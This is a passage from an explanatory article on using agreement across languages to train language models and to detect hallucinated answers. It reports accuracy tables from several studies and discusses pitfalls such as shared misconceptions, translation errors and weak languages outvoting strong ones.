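| Average accuracy in mathematics (%) | Before | Rewarding agreement within each language | Rewarding agreement with English | Rewarding agreement with all languages |
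|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 33.1 | 38.7 | 40.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.2 | 48.8 | 61.0 | 59.6 |

The 14-billion-parameter model improved the most, from 55.2% to 76.9% with all languages together. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, the Swahili score fell from 19.8% to 17.6%. That model was much better in English than in any other language, and rewarding agreement with English alone worked slightly better than using all languages. Its improvement may therefore come more from copying a strong language than from pooling evidence from many.

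All these tasks tested reasoning, not recall. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, and mistakes tend to produce different answers while correct solutions produce the same one. A widespread misconception tends to produce the same wrong answer across languages, so rewarding agreement could strengthen it in every language. It would also make agreement less useful as a check afterwards, because the model would have been trained to give the same answer in each language.

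*CALM* (2025) applies the idea to question answering. It takes the most common answer across languages as the preferred one, although that answer may be wrong. It then translates this answer into the language of each conflicting answer and trains the model on the resulting pairs.

### When agreement and disagreement mislead

When a model gives the same wrong answer in every language and on every try, comparing its answers can't distinguish the misconception from knowledge. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that hallucination detectors pick up consistency rather than correctness. To measure the problem, a tester has to ask questions with known answers, such as those in TruthfulQA, and count how many unanimous answers are wrong.

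A translation error usually makes one language differ from the rest in the same way every time. In one of Duwal's examples, the right answer was "cortex", but the Spanish "corteza" was translated as "crust". Errors in the question are harder to notice. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found one in a human translation of a mathematics test, where "every second glass" costs 60% of the price in English but "each additional glass" does in German. With a full price of $5, four glasses cost $16 in English and $14 in German, so a model that solved both versions correctly would appear to contradict itself. Translating the question back into English can expose such errors.

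If the answers are consistent within each language but differ between languages, they may all be right, each for a different country. Questions with several correct answers can also produce disagreement, even within one language. A tester can name the country in the question, or ask for all the correct answers, and see whether the disagreement disappears.

In *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions about local culture several times each in English and in the local language. They trusted the language with the more consistent answers, without requiring the two languages to agree. They then translated the most typical answer in that language into the other one and used it as training data. Scores on English questions about 16 regions rose from 53.6% to 58.9%, compared with 55.9% when they chose the training answer at random. The average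 score in local languages barely changed, but scores fell by about 3 points in Hausa, Assamese, Sundanese and Amharic. The researchers attribute these drops to the small amount of training data in low-resource languages.

Languages that a model handles poorly can also outvote one it handles well. In Duwal's test, Gemma 2 27B scored 62.0% on English questions without helper languages. It scored 71.6% with high-resource helpers, but only 55.6% with mid-resource helpers and 47.9% with low-resource ones. Testers should suspect this problem if accuracy falls as languages are added, or if the strongest language is often right when the others outvote it. They should therefore measure accuracy in each language before including it in the vote.

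### Asking again in the same language

Checking three languages takes at least seven calls: three answers, two translations of the question and two translations back. A developer could instead use those calls to ask the question seven times in the user's own language. No published study seems to have compared how well the two methods detect false facts with the same number of calls.

The closest comparisons concern reasoning, and they match the number of answers without accounting for the extra work of translation. In *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave three models difficult science questions, either four times in English or once in each of four languages.

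| Average over sets of four answers (%) | Right answer appears, English | Right answer appears, four languages | Majority vote right, English | Majority vote right, four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.9 | 70.0 | 53.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4 | 70.2 | 49.8 | 48.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.3 | 75.5 | 62.9 | 60.0 |

The right answer appeared more often with four languages, but voting worked slightly worse, and for Qwen it got worse still as Gao and colleagues added languages. Part of the increase in right answers may be due to chance, because four guesses on a multiple-choice question are more likely to include the right option when they differ more.

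*Cross-Lingual Consistency* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that voting across several languages was slightly more accurate on mathematics problems than voting in English alone. Gemma 2 9B scored 90.8% with one answer in each of 11 languages and 88.0% with ten answers in English, a difference of seven problems out of 250. Including some languages lowered accuracy. The best set contained six of the 11, but Yu and colleagues chose it using the test problems.

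Neither study measured how well disagreement identifies wrong answers. Results on feedback about a model's own answers are also suggestive. Feng and colleagues found that criticism in related languages worked better, but not for GPT-4 in high-resource languages, where three criticisms in English worked just as well (78.9% and 78.5%).

A fair test would give both methods the same factual questions and the same number of calls, then compare the AUROC of their agreement scores. The repeated answers need some randomness. At the default temperature, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave varying dates for the founding of Kreeda Bharti, which revealed its uncertainty, but when Piratla and colleagues set the temperature to zero, it wrongly answered 1986 every time.

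*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) suggests saving money when checking one model against another by first repeating the question to the same model, then consulting the second model only if the answers are neither very consistent nor very inconsistent. A developer could consult other languages in the same way, but would miss confident errors that occur in only one language. For example, if a model asked for the capital of Canada always answers "Toronto" in Chinese but "Ottawa" in English, its consistent Chinese answers would never trigger the cross-lingual check. The developer should therefore also run that check on a random sample of consistent answers.
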